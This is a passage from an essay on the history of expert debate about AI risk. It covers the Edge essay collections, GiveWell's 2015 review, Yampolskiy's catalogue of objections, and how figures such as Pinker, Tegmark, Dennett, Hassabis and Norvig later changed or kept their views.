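People with such ties did not always hold the same view. CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk, listed the contributors who were its advisers. They included Rees and Tegmark, but also Gopnik, who wrote about how far machines had to go to match a small child.

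The essays are therefore better evidence of the range of arguments about AI than of how many experts would make each one. An unrepresentative group can be useful for showing that range, because a random sample of AI researchers would probably not have included a cosmologist, a security engineer and someone who had thought about how to punish a shopping bot.

### How others used the debates

GiveWell's staff wrote their 2015 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the review as the organisation's first brief look at the subject, written while it was deciding whether to make AI a priority. Open Philanthropy later became one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

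The review recommended that interested readers start with Bostrom's book and then read the 2014 exchange for the response to it. Bensinger at first thought the staff meant the 2015 essays but later corrected his post. The staff had found the objections in the exchange largely unconvincing.

Finding only bad objections to a claim is some evidence that there are no good ones, but how much depends on where you look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a strong objection exists. If a page of short comments would include such an objection 40 per cent of the time, not finding it there lowers the chance that it exists only to about 38 per cent. If a thorough search would find it 90 per cent of the time, not finding it lowers the chance to 9 per cent. Comments on Edge were limited to 500 words, and some commenters had probably not read the book, so reading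 the comments alone was not a thorough search.

GiveWell searched further in early 2014, when its staff spoke to three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich. Russell and Dietterich later answered Edge's question. One of the project's scientific advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu. He warned that AI might upset the military balance between countries, which he thought was one of the least studied risks.

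In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted 35 objections to worrying about AI into six categories and gave each objection a short reply. He cites Lanier's talk for the objection that a malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent people, and answers that a more intelligent attacker can do more harm and is harder to stop. He cites Kelly's comment for the objection that we can reprogram AIs if we don't like what they do, and answers that this would be as hard as switching them off.

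The catalogue is useful for finding arguments, but it reduces Lanier's talk to one. It leaves out what he said about translators and recommendation systems, which took up much more of the talk than killer drones did.

Yampolskiy also tries to explain why people are sceptical. He says some are not experts, some are experts in the wrong field, some haven't read the literature and some have money at stake. These complaints can be fair, but they apply to both sides. Harris and Hawking weren't AI safety researchers either, and Yampolskiy admits he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

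He compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and says there is a broad consensus that AI risk matters. But later in the paper he writes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, which conflicts with his claim of consensus. He is more convincing when he adds that a majority can be wrong, and when he allows that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about machines that nobody has built or can test.

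One of his sceptics is Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who answered the 2015 question. Shermer argued that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of things to go wrong, and that breaking any link prevents the disaster. He is right that one broken link is enough, but we can't judge how unlikely the disaster is from the length of the chain. If five links each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Shermer would have to show that at least one link is very weak. He tried to do that in February 2017, when he borrowed Pinker's argument that people who fear AI are projecting male psychology onto machines.

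### Who changed their minds

Brockman returned to the subject with *Possible Minds* (2019), a book of 25 essays that started from the ideas of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had warned about automatic machines in the mid-twentieth century. Sixteen of the 25 contributors had answered the 2015 question, and most of them had changed their views little. Russell and Tallinn still wanted people to take the danger seriously, and Pinker called scenarios of that danger self-refuting.

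In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker added the argument that the idea of a general intelligence is meaningless, so it makes little sense to ask whether bigger models will achieve it. In 2015 he had been willing to discuss machines that duplicate the human mind, which he thought possible but not worth the money. The new argument is riskier for him, because a machine could do many jobs better than people without meeting anyone's definition of general intelligence.

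Brooks's scorecards show that he still expects a long wait. Lanier had not softened his view either by the end of 2015, when he said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* that the argument was "really about religion".

Harris, one of those worried about AI, became a campaigner. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, reports that he called uncontrolled AI one of the most pressing issues of our time and complained that people can't summon the right emotional response to it. Bostrom still thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and he repeats this view in an interview in The Creative Process' *Highlights*. But in 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if it turned out well.

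Tegmark's proposals changed more than his view of the danger. Pogue's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* reports that late in 2015 he still said the machines people feared might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years. At that time he was asking for research, and he wanted the field to become more "robust and beneficial". In March 2023 his Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, on the grounds that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. In the autumn of 2025 the institute went further, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

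Dennett, who died in 2024, became far more alarmed without accepting Bostrom's argument. In *Possible Minds* he wrote that we need intelligent tools, not artificial conscious agents. Once chatbots could pass for people, he argued in *The Atlantic* in May 2023 that "counterfeit people" were the most dangerous artefacts in human history. He reasoned that we instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as though it had a mind, so companies could use such programs to manipulate us and destroy the trust that a free society depends on. He wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people. He had already feared misplaced trust in 2015, but he no longer thought that clear thinking would be enough protection.

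The founders of DeepMind changed their views mainly on when human-level AI would arrive. In January 2015 they expected it to take a generation, and were glad that this would give people time to deal with safety. Ten years later Hassabis said on American television that it was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. If he is right, there will be less time for safety work than the founders had counted on. He had said in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Suleyman now worries openly about whether anyone could contain a powerful system, and made containment the central theme of a 2023 book.

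Legg seems to have changed his views the least of the three. In a 2011 interview he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and named AI as his number one risk for the century. That date is much sooner than the estimate of a generation in the essay he co-signed four years later, so the essay may have been a compromise between the founders, or worded to calm people down.

Norvig's change of view is the most surprising. In 2015 he wrote that adding AI to a complicated world does not fundamentally change things, and he found talk of intelligence as a superpower exaggerated. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Norvig signed it, as did Hassabis, Legg, Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark, Rees and Harris. That October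 he and a colleague argued that the leading models already counted as artificial general intelligence.

However, a signature is a poor guide to what someone believes. Schneier signed the same statement but wrote on his blog a few days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious risks but no reason to panic. The press coverage surprised him.
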